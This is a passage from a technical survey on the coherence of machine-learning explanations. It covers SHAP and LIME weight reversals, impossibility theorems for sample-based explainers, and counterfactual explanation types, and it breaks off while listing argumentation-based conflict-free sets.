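SHAP splits this amount by revealing the features in both possible orders and averaging each feature's contribution. If the first feature is revealed first, the expected output stays at 0.5, because the second feature is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Revealing the second feature then raises the output to 1, so the second feature gets the full +0.5. In the other order, the first feature gets it, so each feature averages +0.25. At (1, 1) the output is 0, so whichever feature is revealed last lowers the expected output from 0.5 to 0, and each feature averages −0.25.

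The value "second feature = 1" thus counts towards class 1 at (0, 1) and against it at (1, 1). The calculation uses all four instances, so sampling does not cause these opposite signs. Conflicts between sample-based reasons, by contrast, disappear once the sample covers the whole feature space.

LIME's weights can reverse in the same way. Suppose LIME fits its model to each of the four instances once, counting the explained instance fully, the copies with one changed feature half as much, and the copy with two changes a quarter as much. Least squares then gives each feature value a weight of +1/3 at (0, 1) and −1/3 at (1, 1). The fitted model's output at (0, 1) is 7/9, while the classifier's is 1.

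Overall importance scores don't show these reversals, because they usually average the sizes of the weights and ignore the signs. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) reports a SHAP importance of 3.19 for each of the two features in a boosted-tree model trained on exclusive-or. The scores should be equal, since neither feature alone carries any information about the output and the two together determine it. But the scores don't reveal that each feature value pushes the output up in half of its instances and down in the other half.

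### Why the weights have to vary

SHAP weights add up to the prediction minus the average prediction φ₀, which is the same for every instance. Suppose that each weight depended only on the value of its own feature, so that a salary of 40K had the same weight for every customer. The model would then be additive, meaning a sum of functions of one feature each, *f*(*x*) = φ₀ + φ₁(*x*₁) + … + φₙ(*x*ₙ). So if a model is not additive, at least one feature value must get different weights in different instances. The same argument applies to every method whose weights add up to the prediction minus a constant.

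Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove the converse for the usual version of SHAP, which draws the unrevealed features independently of the revealed ones. If the model is additive, each feature's weight is its own function minus that function's average, whatever values the other features have.

Few classifiers are additive. If the explained output is the class itself, coded as 0 or 1, an additive model can use only one feature. If it used two, some change to the first would raise the output by *p*, and some change to the second would raise it by *q*. Making both changes in turn from an output *c* would give three different outputs, *c*, *c* + *p* and *c* + *p* + *q*, but there are only two classes. Programs usually explain a numerical score instead, which can be additive in several features. Logistic regression, for example, adds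 up one term per feature and converts the total into a probability. The total is additive, so each feature's SHAP weight depends only on that feature, but the probability generally is not.

Weights can vary in size without changing sign. The table compares exclusive-or with the classifier "and", which returns 1 only if both features are 1. All four instances are again equally likely.

| Instance | Exclusive-or: output | Exclusive-or: weight of each feature | "And": output | "And": weight of first feature | "And": weight of second feature |
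|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.375 | +0.125 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | −0.25 | 1 | +0.375 | +0.375 |

In "and", the value 1 always has a positive weight and the value 0 always has a negative one. Bordt and von Luxburg's analysis explains why exclusive-or differs. Any model is the sum of a constant, an effect for each single feature, and an interaction term for each pair, each triple and so on. A feature's SHAP weight is its own effect plus an equal share of each interaction it is part of, such as half of a pair's term or a third of a triple's. In "and", the value 1 has an effect of +0.25 of its own, and its share of the interaction, +0.125 or −0.125, is too small to change the sign. In exclusive-or, neither feature has an effect of its own, so the weight has the same sign as the interaction.

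A reader cannot tell from a single list of weights which of these situations produced it. A feature may even have zero weight because it takes part in several interactions that cancel out.

Weights can be steady because the model has missed an interaction between features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) considers data in which the class depends on the product of two features. A linear model cannot represent this interaction, and its SHAP weight for each feature depends on that feature alone. In a decision tree, which can represent the interaction, the SHAP weight for one feature contains a term that depends on the other. As a result, the linear model's explanations look more consistent than the tree's.

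Reporting interactions separately removes some of the variation. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) replaces the list of weights with a table that has an entry for each pair of features. For exclusive-or at (0, 1), the table would show zero for each feature alone and a total of +0.5 for the pair. If interactions of every size were reported separately, each combination of values would have the same number in every instance that contains it. However, *n* features have 2ⁿ combinations, and large interactions are hard to measure. In a test with artificial functions, Bordt and von Luxburg could precisely estimate an interaction of three features. They could reliably detect one of seven features, but estimating it precisely would have taken prohibitively many samples.

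### Whether the variation is a contradiction

One can read a SHAP weight as a feature's share of the difference between a single prediction and the average prediction. A share of +0.25 at (0, 1) is then compatible with a share of −0.25 at (1, 1), because each is a share of a different prediction's difference from the average. Even for one instance, the shares depend on what it is compared with. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two numbers, so its output at (1, 1) is 1. When (1, 1) is compared with (0, 0), each feature gets a weight of 1/2. When it is compared with (1, 0), the second feature gets a weight of 1 and the first gets 0, because only the second feature's value differs. If weights imply nothing about other inputs, they cannot conflict there, and coherence does not apply to them.

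People nevertheless use weights to draw conclusions about other inputs. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they trained a classifier to distinguish texts about Christianity from texts about atheism, and it was right on 94 per cent of the texts held back from training. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. They concluded that nobody should trust the classifier, which is a judgement about texts it has yet to see. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who uses SHAP weights to judge what would happen if someone acted on the highlighted feature.

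The simplest way to turn weights into a reason is to keep the feature value that counts most towards the predicted class. For exclusive-or, where the two features tie, this can make "second feature = 1" the reason for class 1 at (0, 1) and for class 0 at (1, 1). The "and" classifier can also produce a conflict, even though the signs of its weights never change. At (1, 1) the reason for class 1 can be "first feature = 1", while at (1, 0) the reason for class 0 is "second feature = 0". Both reasons apply to (1, 0), so stable signs don't guarantee coherence. Keeping more values per explanation makes conflicts rarer, but avoiding them for exclusive-or requires both values, which is the whole instance. The same trade-off applies to methods that build rules from weights.

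Amgoud and colleagues, in their paper with the zoo animals, class LIME with Anchors among the methods that give sufficient reasons. They attribute the incorrect explanations of both to a theorem that sample-based methods cannot combine certain properties. The classification suits Anchors, whose rules are sets of conditions, but it suits LIME only if one treats the values with the highest weights as a reason. The paper defines an explanation as a set of feature values, so the theorem does not apply to LIME until someone chooses a way to convert its weights into such a set. Even then, it is doubtful that the theorem explains LIME's errors, because LIME's least-squares fit never checks whether an instance of another class shares the selected values. In the audit by Ignatiev and his co-authors, LIME's explanations usually had enough values but the wrong ones, which suggests that the linear fit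 caused the errors.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) show how weights could imply something definite about other inputs. They code each yes-or-no feature as +1 or −1, allow at most *k* nonzero weights, and require the weighted sum of an instance *x*'s values to equal its prediction. The explanation then covers every instance with the same weighted sum. If no combination of weights cancels out, these are exactly the instances that share *x*'s values on the features with nonzero weights, so sets of values are a special case. Two explanations are incoherent if they cover a common instance but explain different classes. This cannot happen if each explanation covers only instances of the class it explains, for the same reason that sufficient reasons never conflict.

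LIME does not meet the requirement, because its weighted sum generally misses the prediction, as the 7/9 above illustrates. Koriche and colleagues' methods meet it, but they do not guarantee the right class for every covered instance, so conflicts remain possible. Minimising the error over the covered instances is intractable for neural networks, so they minimise the average error of the linear fit instead, much as LIME does. They prove that the error on the covered instances is at most (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ times the average error of the linear fit, where σ is larger when the instances lie closer to *x*. Near *x* the factor is close to 1. Over the whole feature space, where σ is 0, it is 2ᵏ, or 32 for a five-feature explanation, so a good local fit is much weaker evidence of a good fit on distant inputs.

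### When explanations rule anything out

Günther and colleagues ask what a user can deduce from an explanation. The user starts with some background knowledge, expressed as a class of functions that includes the model. The prediction at *x* rules out the functions with a different output there. The explanation rules out those that would have received a different explanation. An explanation is *informative* if, with positive probability over a random sample of other inputs, it rules out some pattern of outputs on the sample that the prediction alone had left open. The user learns nothing from an uninformative explanation about the model's outputs on any finite dataset, except in cases with probability zero.

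Their theorems about SHAP and Anchors concern decision trees that split on one feature at a time, with data spread continuously over the whole space.

| What the user knows about the tree | SHAP | Anchors with a precision between 0 and 1 | Anchors with a precision of exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its depth | uninformative | uninformative | informative |
| A limit on its depth | informative | informative | informative |

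SHAP fails on deep trees because its weights depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one exact feature value with *x*. When features vary continuously, randomly drawn points share no value with *x*. A deep enough tree can therefore put each sampled point in its own tiny region, assign that region any output, and still produce the required weights at *x*. The problem remains even for additive models built from deep one-feature trees. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution at *x* exactly for these models, but the contribution at a slightly different value could be anything.

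An anchor with a precision of 95 per cent allows exceptions in 5 per cent of the region it covers. Any finite sample fits into an arbitrarily small part of that region, so all the sampled points could be exceptions. An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is a sufficient reason, up to exceptions with zero probability, so the class is known throughout the region. Collecting more explanations does not help, because the negative results also hold for any finite number of SHAP explanations and any finite number of non-overlapping anchors.

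A depth limit changes the outcome because a tree of depth *K* has at most 2ᴷ leaves, and so at most 2ᴷ different outputs. Once a sample contains all of those outputs, the tree can no longer match arbitrary weights. The user has to know the limit, however, because someone who thinks the tree might be deep learns nothing from the explanation, even if the tree is shallow.

These results apply only partly to the finite feature spaces in which coherence is defined, because random instances there often share values with *x*. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for functions that are constant on each cell of a fixed grid, if every cell has nonzero probability, and a finite feature space resembles such a grid. Exclusive-or is an extreme case, because it is the only one of the eight two-class classifiers returning 1 at (0, 1) that gives both features a weight of +0.25 there. A user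 who knows that the four instances are equally likely can therefore work out the entire classifier from a single explanation, although the signs of the weights would mislead anyone who read them as general reasons.

With more features, such deductions soon become weak, because *n* weights constrain 2ⁿ outputs only slightly. They can also fail completely if some combinations of values never occur. When Günther and colleagues placed all the data on the diagonal of a square grid, SHAP became uninformative for functions with a known average of zero, because changing a model's outputs off the diagonal, where there was no data, could produce any weights.

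Under this definition, an explanation is informative if it excludes even one pattern, however useless that is to the person who receives it. But it must exclude the pattern with certainty; making it unlikely is not enough. The researchers accept that uninformative explanations may still be useful for debugging, but they object to relying on them in legal or safety-critical decisions.

### Weights with stable signs

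Another response is to look for weights whose signs change less often. In *Locally Invariant Explanations*, Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2023) argue that it makes little sense to advise one loan applicant to increase their salary and a very similar one to reduce it. They measure *unidirectionality* by taking, for each feature, the difference between the numbers of positive and negative weights across nearby examples, dividing it by the number of examples, and averaging the results over the features. The score is 1 if no sign changes, and it is 0 for the SHAP weights of exclusive-or over all four instances.

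Their method, LINEX, draws two random samples from the altered copies of an instance and fits a linear model to each. The explanation is the sum of the two models. LINEX adjusts the models in turn, each time choosing the weights that make the sum best fit that model's sample, and no weight may exceed a fixed limit in size. If the best-fitting weights for a feature have opposite signs in the two samples, one model's weight rises to the limit, the other's falls to the opposite limit, and the sum is zero. If they have the same sign, the sum settles at the best-fitting weight closer to zero. Dhurandhar and colleagues prove this for two samples in which the features are independent.

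A function that rises abruptly and then falls along one input illustrates the effect. Separate fits gave this input weights of −0.033 and 0.084, a fit to the pooled data gave 0.029, and LINEX gave zero. The function rises steadily along the other input, which kept a weight of 0.093.

On a dataset of iris flowers, LINEX raised the unidirectionality score from LIME's 0.65 to 0.80, while SHAP scored 0.66. It also reduced the average difference between the weights of neighbouring flowers from 0.319 to 0.044. On medical spending data, where LIME already scored 0.98, LINEX brought no improvement. Across 40 comparisons on five datasets, which also covered the accuracy of the fit, LINEX did significantly better than the alternatives in 21 and worse in five. In one of those five, on images of clothing, its average error in reproducing the model's output was 0.100, against 0.001 for a variant of LIME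 that uses realistic copies.

Experts at a financial institution reviewed LINEX's explanations of a fraud detector and found that the weights, especially their signs, made sense in 913 of 1,000 cases. This is evidence that the explanations match what experts expect, but a faithful explanation of a badly trained model would not match those expectations.

LINEX guarantees nothing beyond the neighbourhood of each instance. In the experiments, both samples came from the same pool of altered copies, so they should give a feature opposite signs mainly when its slope is small compared with the sampling noise. For exclusive-or, if the copies mostly stay close to the instance, both samples would usually give the second feature a positive weight at (0, 1) and a negative one at (1, 1), so LINEX would keep the reversal. A method that enforced one sign per feature over the whole space would have to give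 both features zero weight, although together they determine every output. Dhurandhar and colleagues found a milder version of this problem near class boundaries. In six images of clothing, blanking out the pixels that the LIME variant ranked highest changed the predicted class, but blanking out LINEX's top pixels did not.

### Weights as advice on changing a decision

Stable signs matter most to people who want to know how to get a different decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that stability and useful advice can be incompatible. They treat the weights as a direction in which to change the features. A method is *recourse sensitive* if, whenever a user can reach a satisfactory output by a change of limited size, the weights point towards an input that achieves this. It is *robust* if the weights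 vary continuously, so that they never jump between almost identical inputs. For some continuous models, no method has both properties. Such a model exists for every goal that depends only on the model's output before and after the change, provided that for some starting outputs the goal is attainable and not already met.

The idea of the proof can be shown with one feature and the model *f*(*x*) = *x*². Suppose that a user can change *x* by at most 2 and wants to raise the output by at least 1. Moving left achieves this from any *x* up to 3/4, and moving right achieves it from any *x* of at least −3/4. The weight must therefore be negative below −3/4, where only moving left works, and positive above 3/4, where only moving right works. If the weight is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. A user who follows a weight of zero leaves *x* unchanged, even though moving in either direction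 would have worked there.

Similar users can therefore need opposite advice. LINEX gives a feature zero weight when the signs disagree, and its designers recommend this for advising users, but it would leave a user at *x* = 0 with no advice.

Fokkema and colleagues also tested LIME, SHAP and two gradient-based methods on a program that accepts a profile picture if the average brightness of the person differs enough from that of the background. For one rejected picture, every method gave nearly the same weight to all pixels. Brightening or darkening the whole picture equally leaves the contrast unchanged, whereas darkening only the background would have got the picture accepted.

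Some models allow explanations that are both robust and recourse sensitive. If the acceptable inputs form a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, then weights that point to the nearest acceptable input have both properties. Linear classifiers satisfy this condition, but adding a single quadratic term can break it. The theorem also assumes that features vary continuously. On a finite feature space every method is trivially continuous, so the practical concern is how much the weights change between neighbouring instances.

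Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning a set of directions instead of one. For *f*(*x*) = *x*², the explanation would be "decrease *x*" when *x* is below −3/4, "increase *x*" when *x* is above 3/4, and both options in between. A small change in the input might add or remove an option, but would never replace the only recommendation with its opposite.

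## Which properties an explainer cannot have together

The theorem by Fokkema and colleagues shows that attribution weights cannot have two desirable properties together. Explanations that consist of feature values have similar limits. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui list ten properties people might want from an explainer that works from a sample, and determine which combinations are possible. Their central result is that no explainer can explain every sampled instance, leave out every superfluous value and avoid every conflict.

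### The ten properties

In the table, *D* is the sample, *x* is an instance in *D*, and L(*D*, *x*) is the set of explanations that the explainer L returns for the class κ(*x*). The letter *E* stands for any explanation in L(*D*, *x*), except in the completeness rows, where it stands for any set of values of *x*. An explainer has a property only if the condition holds for every classifier, every sample and every instance in the sample.

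| Property | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values of the instance it explains. | *E* ⊆ *x* |
| Validity | No sampled instance of another class contains the explanation. | No *y* in *D* has *E* ⊆ *y* and κ(*y*) ≠ κ(*x*) |
| Success | Every sampled instance gets at least one explanation. | L(*D*, *x*) ≠ ∅ |
| Coherence | Explanations of different classes are never compatible. | If κ(*x*) ≠ κ(*x*′) and *E*′ is in L(*D*, *x*′), then *E* ∪ *E*′ gives some feature two values |
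| Irreducibility | Dropping any value lets in a sampled counterexample. | For each value *v* in *E*, some *y* in *D* has *E* ∖ {*v*} ⊆ *y* and κ(*y*) ≠ κ(*x*) |
| Strong irreducibility | Dropping any value lets in a counterexample, sampled or not. | The same, with *y* anywhere in the feature space |
| Completeness | The explainer returns every sample-based reason. | If *E* is not in L(*D*, *x*), some *y* in *D* has *E* ⊆ *y* and κ(*y*) ≠ κ(*x*) |
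| Strong completeness | The explainer returns every sufficient reason. | The same, with *y* anywhere in the feature space |
| Monotonicity | A larger sample never removes an explanation. | If *D* ⊆ *D*′, then L(*D*, *x*) ⊆ L(*D*′, *x*) |
| Counter-monotonicity | A larger sample never adds an explanation. | If *D* ⊆ *D*′, then L(*D*′, *x*) ⊆ L(*D*, *x*) |

An explainer has both feasibility and validity exactly when it returns only sample-based reasons. The full list of an instance's values is always a sample-based reason because no other instance contains it, so completeness implies success.

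The strong versions have misleading names, since each is easier to satisfy than the ordinary version. A sampled counterexample is also a counterexample in the feature space, so irreducibility implies strong irreducibility. The converse fails for exclusive-or if the sample contains only (0, 0) and (0, 1). The only sufficient reason for the class of (0, 0) consists of both its values. It is strongly irreducible but not irreducible, because no sampled instance contradicts "second feature = 0" on its own. To satisfy irreducibility, the explainer must therefore drop a value that the true reason needs.

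### Coherent explanations fit the sample

An explainer with success, feasibility and coherence also has validity, by the argument in the first section. If a sampled instance contained an explanation for a different class, then by success and feasibility it would also contain one for its own class. The two explanations would conflict, which coherence rules out.

The proof needs all three assumptions. The empty explanation contains no values, so it applies to every instance. An explainer that always returns it has success and feasibility, but neither coherence nor validity. An explainer that returns it for one class and gives no explanation for the others has feasibility and coherence, but lacks validity. Without feasibility, an explainer for two classes could justify class 0 by "first feature = 0" and class 1 by "first feature = 1", whatever values the instances have. Its explanations would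 never conflict, but many could have counterexamples in the sample.

### Why one property has to go

Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui prove their central theorem with a sample of three instances.

| First feature | Second feature | Class | Irreducible sample-based reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | second feature = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | first feature = 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | first feature = 0 and second feature = 0 |

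Suppose an explainer has feasibility, success, coherence and irreducibility. It then also has validity, so it returns only sample-based reasons. For the instance (0, 1), "first feature = 0" is not such a reason, because (0, 0) shares this value and has class 2. "Second feature = 1" is a sample-based reason, because no other sampled instance has that value. Adding the first feature's value would make the explanation reducible. Since success requires the explainer to return something, it returns "second feature = 1". By the same reasoning, it returns "first feature = 1" for (1, 0). But the unsampled instance (1, 1) satisfies both explanations, which are for different classes. This contradicts coherence, so no explainer has all four properties.

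The instance (0, 0) is essential to the proof because without it, the explainer could use the first feature for both decisions, with "first feature = 0" for class 0 and "first feature = 1" for class 1. A conflict can also arise with only two classes if there are three features. Let (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have class 0, and let (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have class 1. The instances (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0) differ only in the second feature, so any reason for the class of (0, 1, 0) must include "second feature = 1", and this value is enough on its own. Likewise, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1) differ only in the first feature, so the only irreducible reason for the class of (1, 0, 1) is "first feature = 1". The two reasons conflict at (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1).

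The theorem rules out an explainer that gives short, conflict-free explanations for every sample, but some samples do allow them. In the hiking table, for example, an explainer could justify all seven predictions by whether the person is on vacation.

In the three-instance sample, adding one value to either explanation removes the conflict. If the explanation of (0, 1) becomes "first feature = 0 and second feature = 1", it no longer applies to (1, 1). Lengthening the explanation of (1, 0) also removes the conflict. The sample gives no reason to prefer either repair, and which explanations are true depends only on the class of (1, 1). If that class is 1, "first feature = 1" is a sufficient reason and the explanation of (0, 1) needs both values. If it is 0, "second feature = 1" is sufficient and the explanation of (1, 0) needs both. If it is 2, both explanations need both values, so either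 repair alone leaves one explanation false.

### The other impossible combinations

There are five minimal incompatible sets of properties. No explainer can have all the properties in any of these sets, but dropping any one property other than feasibility or validity makes the rest of that set possible together.

| Incompatible properties | What this means for a user |
|---|---|
| Feasibility, success, coherence, irreducibility | Explanations for every decision, with no value that the sample makes superfluous, will sometimes conflict. |
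| Feasibility, coherence, completeness | Someone who asks for every reason that fits the sample will sometimes get conflicting ones. |
| Strong irreducibility, strong completeness | A full list of the true reasons includes some with superfluous values. |
| Feasibility, validity, success, irreducibility, monotonicity | New data may force the explainer to withdraw a short explanation. |
| Feasibility, validity, success, irreducibility, counter-monotonicity | New data may force the explainer to give an explanation that it did not give before. |

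The three-instance sample also shows that feasibility, coherence and completeness are incompatible. Completeness implies success, and the three together then imply validity. An explainer with all three properties would therefore have to return exactly the sample-based reasons, including the two that conflict at (1, 1).

An explainer cannot have both strong irreducibility and strong completeness. Suppose the classifier assigns both (0, 1) and (1, 1) to class 0. Then "second feature = 1" is a sufficient reason for the class of (0, 1), and so is the longer set "first feature = 0 and second feature = 1". Strong completeness requires the explainer to return both sets, but strong irreducibility forbids the longer one.

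A smaller sample shows why the two combinations that concern new data are impossible. If (0, 0) has class 0 and (0, 1) has class 1, the only irreducible reason for the class of (0, 0) is "second feature = 0". Now add the instance (1, 0) with class 1. It is a counterexample to that reason, so validity requires the explainer to withdraw it, which monotonicity forbids. The only remaining reason is "first feature = 0 and second feature = 0". Success requires the explainer to return this reason, but counter-monotonicity forbids it because it was not among the earlier explanations.

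### What an explainer can have

The largest possible combinations also number five. All of them include feasibility and validity, so the table lists only the other properties.

| Compatible properties, besides feasibility and validity | An explainer that has them returns | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Success, completeness, strong completeness, counter-monotonicity | all sample-based reasons | Every true reason, mixed with false ones that may conflict. New data can only shorten the list. |
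| Success, irreducibility, strong irreducibility | all minimal sample-based reasons | Short explanations for every decision, which may conflict and which new data may replace. |
| Success, coherence, monotonicity, counter-monotonicity, strong completeness | all sufficient reasons | True and permanent explanations, many of them with superfluous values. |
| Success, coherence, monotonicity, counter-monotonicity, strong irreducibility | all minimal sufficient reasons | True and permanent explanations without superfluous values. |
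| Coherence, irreducibility, strong irreducibility, monotonicity, counter-monotonicity | nothing | No errors and no explanations. |

Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui prove by cases that the two lists are exhaustive for combinations that include feasibility and validity. Only the explainer that returns all sample-based reasons has completeness as well as feasibility and validity, so completeness determines every other property. An explainer with neither completeness nor success cannot have more properties than one that never returns anything. The remaining explainers, which have success without completeness, may have irreducibility, only its strong version, or neither, and each case leads to one of the other rows.

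An explainer can return sufficient reasons only if it knows how the classifier treats the whole feature space, which is rarely feasible for a black box. This is why they only seem to be an exception to the central theorem, even though minimal sufficient reasons have success, coherence and strong irreducibility. The pairing of monotonicity and counter-monotonicity in the table suggests the same limit. If enlarging the sample can neither remove nor add explanations, then any two samples that contain *x* give the same explanations as their union, and so the same as each other. An explainer with both properties therefore uses nothing in the sample except the explained instance.

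The properties in the last row are compatible, but hardly any explainer has them all. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui prove compatibility with an explainer that never returns anything. If the sample contains only *x*, it has no counterexample that could make a value necessary, so irreducibility allows only the empty explanation. By counter-monotonicity, a larger sample cannot add any others. By validity, the empty explanation must be dropped once the sample contains two classes. Some useful explainers satisfy coherence and irreducibility, but they have to give up counter-monotonicity as well as success.

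### Minimality in the 2023 theorem

In a theorem published in 2023, Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier conclude that an explainer working from a sample cannot have both success and coherence. They don't list irreducibility as a separate condition because they consider only explainers whose explanations are minimal sample-based reasons, which makes those explainers irreducible by definition.

The two theorems exclude the same explainers. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui prove that an explainer has feasibility, validity and irreducibility exactly when it returns only minimal sample-based reasons. The 2023 definitions also require every class to appear in the sample, and the three-instance sample meets this condition, so it proves the earlier theorem too. The running example in the 2023 paper is another illustration, with seven instances and eight minimal reasons. Any conflict-free selection of these reasons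 explains at most six of the instances.

In 2023 the choice was between explaining every instance, with errors, and leaving some instances unexplained. The 2024 analysis treats minimality as a separate property, which adds the option of longer explanations and makes success and coherence compatible again. The simplest proof is an explainer that returns all the feature values of the instance. Two different instances always differ in at least one feature, so these explanations never conflict, though Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui admit that they are useless.

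### Whether brevity is the right sacrifice

Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui would give up irreducibility and completeness to keep success and coherence. They argue for keeping success because legislators want people affected by automated decisions to receive an explanation, and coherence because explanations should not be erroneous. As evidence of what legislators want, they cite the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law and the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. As of December 2026, most of the resulting EU law has applied since 2 August 2026, but its rules for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III start on 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

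The legal argument supports success only if the explanations are usable. An explainer that returns the whole instance formally has success, but a rejected loan applicant learns nothing from hearing that the decision follows from every entry on the form. A right to an explanation is therefore also a reason to limit length. The argument about errors is also incomplete. Coherence is necessary for every explanation to be true, since conflicting explanations always include a false one, but it is not sufficient. Coherent explanations can all be false, as in the two-feature example from the first section, so making explanations longer doesn't guarantee that they are true.

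A coherent explainer can give explanations that are not very informative, as Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui acknowledge about their zoo example. One of their coherent explainers returns only reasons that conflict with no other sample-based reason. It uses 14 of the 16 features to justify classifying the antelope as a mammal: the antelope has hair, teeth, a backbone, a tail and four legs, gives milk, breathes air and is at least the size of a cat, and it has no feathers, lays no eggs, doesn't fly, doesn't live in water, is not a predator and is not venomous. The explanation omits only fins and domestication. Dropping any one of the 14 values would make it conflict with some sample-based reason.

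Explanations that give up irreducibility may still include few superfluous values. For a decision tree that agrees with the black box on all 101 animals, the reason for the antelope is "gives milk" and the reason for the crow is "has feathers and gives no milk". These two explanations are coherent, and only "gives no milk" is superfluous given the sample. The theorem shows that some samples require extra values, but not how many, and the number depends heavily on the method.

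*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) cites cognitive science research showing that people generally prefer short explanations. This preference counts against a method that routinely lists most of the features, though it doesn't prove that people understand short explanations better or draw fewer false conclusions from them.

How much coherence matters also depends on who reads the explanations. An applicant who receives one explanation and never applies it to anyone else will not notice a conflict, but extra values make that explanation harder to read. An auditor who compares hundreds of explanations, or an adviser who uses them to predict decisions about new clients, will encounter conflicts and may accept longer explanations to avoid them.

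### Explanations of what would have changed the decision

The ten properties concern reasons for the decision the classifier made. A counterfactual explanation states how the decision could have been different, for instance that Alice would have qualified for a loan if her annual income had been $35K. Amgoud and Cooper also analyze these explanations axiomatically, using nine properties. They place no limit on which instances the explainer can use, so gaps in a sample cannot cause any of the incompatibilities they find.

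Three of the properties are general. Success requires every instance to have at least one explanation, non-triviality forbids the empty explanation, and equivalence requires all instances of a class to have the same explanations. Three others restrict which values an explanation may contain. Feasibility allows only values that the instance has, coreness allows only values that every instance of its class has, and novelty allows only values that the instance lacks.

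The last three properties specify what an explanation guarantees:

- Sceptical validity: changing exactly the named values of the instance, to any other values, changes its class.
- Weak validity: putting the named values into the instance changes its class.
- Strong validity: no instance with the named values has the original class.

Different combinations of these properties define five types of counterfactual explanation. Amgoud and Cooper illustrate them with a classifier that chooses where to take a friend, based on the temperature (hot, mild or freezing) and the friend's favourite activity (climbing, reading or skiing). It picks the beach on every hot day, the mountain for a climber on a mild day or a skier on a freezing day, and the cinema in all other cases.

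| Type | Defining properties | Example | Exists for every decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Coreness, non-triviality | "Hot" for the beach: without heat, the decision is never the beach. | no |
| Sceptical necessary reason | Feasibility, sceptical validity | "Mild" for a climber on a mild day: at any other temperature, this friend would not go to the mountain. | no |
| Global sufficient reason | Strong validity | "Mild" against the beach: nobody goes to the beach on a mild day. | yes |
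| Sceptical sufficient reason | Novelty, strong validity | "Reading" against the mountain, for a climber on a mild day: no reader goes to the mountain. | no |
| Credulous sufficient reason | Novelty, weak validity | "Skiing" for a reader on a freezing day: the decision changes from the cinema to the mountain. | yes |

The credulous type gives the weakest guarantee. A skier goes to the mountain on a freezing day but to the cinema on a mild one, so "skiing" changes the reader's decision only at the current temperature. Yet Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing counterfactual methods produce this type, because they look for the closest input with a different class. The methods differ mainly in how they measure closeness.

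Amgoud and Cooper find seven incompatible sets of properties, all of which include success. Two of these sets contain properties that conflict for any classifier. In one, feasibility and novelty together allow only the empty explanation, which non-triviality forbids. In the other, feasibility rules out weak validity, because putting an instance's own values back into it cannot change the classifier's decision.

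Exclusive-or proves four of the other incompatibilities. It assigns (0, 0) and (1, 1) to the same class, although they have no value in common. No value is therefore core to that class, so coreness allows only the empty explanation, which non-triviality forbids. Equivalence requires the same explanations for both instances. Under feasibility, such an explanation could contain only values that both instances have, and under novelty only values that both lack. No such values exist, so again only the empty explanation remains. Novelty also conflicts with strong validity, because every value that (0, 0) lacks is a value of (1, 1), so any set of new values occurs in an instance of the original class.

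The remaining set consists of success, feasibility and sceptical validity. The friend whose favourite activity is reading, and who goes to the cinema on a freezing day, is a counterexample. This friend would still go to the cinema if the day were mild, if the favourite activity were climbing, or if the day were mild and the favourite activity were skiing. So changing the weather, the activity or both does not guarantee a different decision.

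None of the nine properties corresponds to coherence. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui had suggested an axiomatic study of counterfactual-style explanations computed from samples, which could again conflict. The 2026 analysis assumes the whole feature space, so the sample-based case remains open.

Choosing between necessary and sufficient reasons again means choosing between brevity and success. Amgoud and Cooper compare the five types of explanation and conclude that necessary reasons, when they exist, fit human preferences better than sufficient ones. Necessary reasons identify what has to change without listing the alternatives, so they are usually shorter and fewer. For a climber on a hot day, "hot" is the only global necessary reason for the beach, while there are eight global sufficient reasons against it. But the classifier has no global necessary reason for the mountain or the cinema.

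## Keeping explanations short and leaving some decisions unexplained

If every explanation must be minimal and no two may conflict, some decisions must go unexplained. The explainer then has to choose which reasons to withdraw. Dropping either of two conflicting reasons removes the conflict, but the sample isn't enough to tell which one is false. Amgoud (2021) and Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier (2023) based this choice on argumentation theory, which studies which claims can be accepted together when some contradict others.

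### From reasons to arguments

The method has five steps:

1. Pair each minimal sample-based reason with the class it explains. Each pair is an *argument*. A reason shared by several instances gives only one argument.
2. Let two arguments *attack* each other if their reasons conflict. Attacks are always mutual, and arguments for the same class never attack each other.
3. Find every maximal conflict-free set. This is a set of arguments that don't attack each other, to which no further argument can be added without an attack.
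4. Select some of these sets by a fixed rule.
5. Keep only the arguments that all the selected sets share. The explanations of an instance are the surviving reasons that it contains.

The hiking table gives five arguments, with four attacks between them.

| Argument | People it explains | Arguments that attack it |
|---|---|---|
| no vacation, so no hike | 1, 3, 5, 6 | "no meeting" |
| meeting, so no hike | 1, 3, 5, 6 | "vacation" |
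| concert but no exhibition, so no hike | 5 | "vacation", "no meeting" |
| vacation, so hike | 2, 4, 7 | "meeting", "concert but no exhibition" |
| no meeting, so hike | 2, 4, 7 | "no vacation", "concert but no exhibition" |

In her lecture, Amgoud lists the four maximal conflict-free sets:

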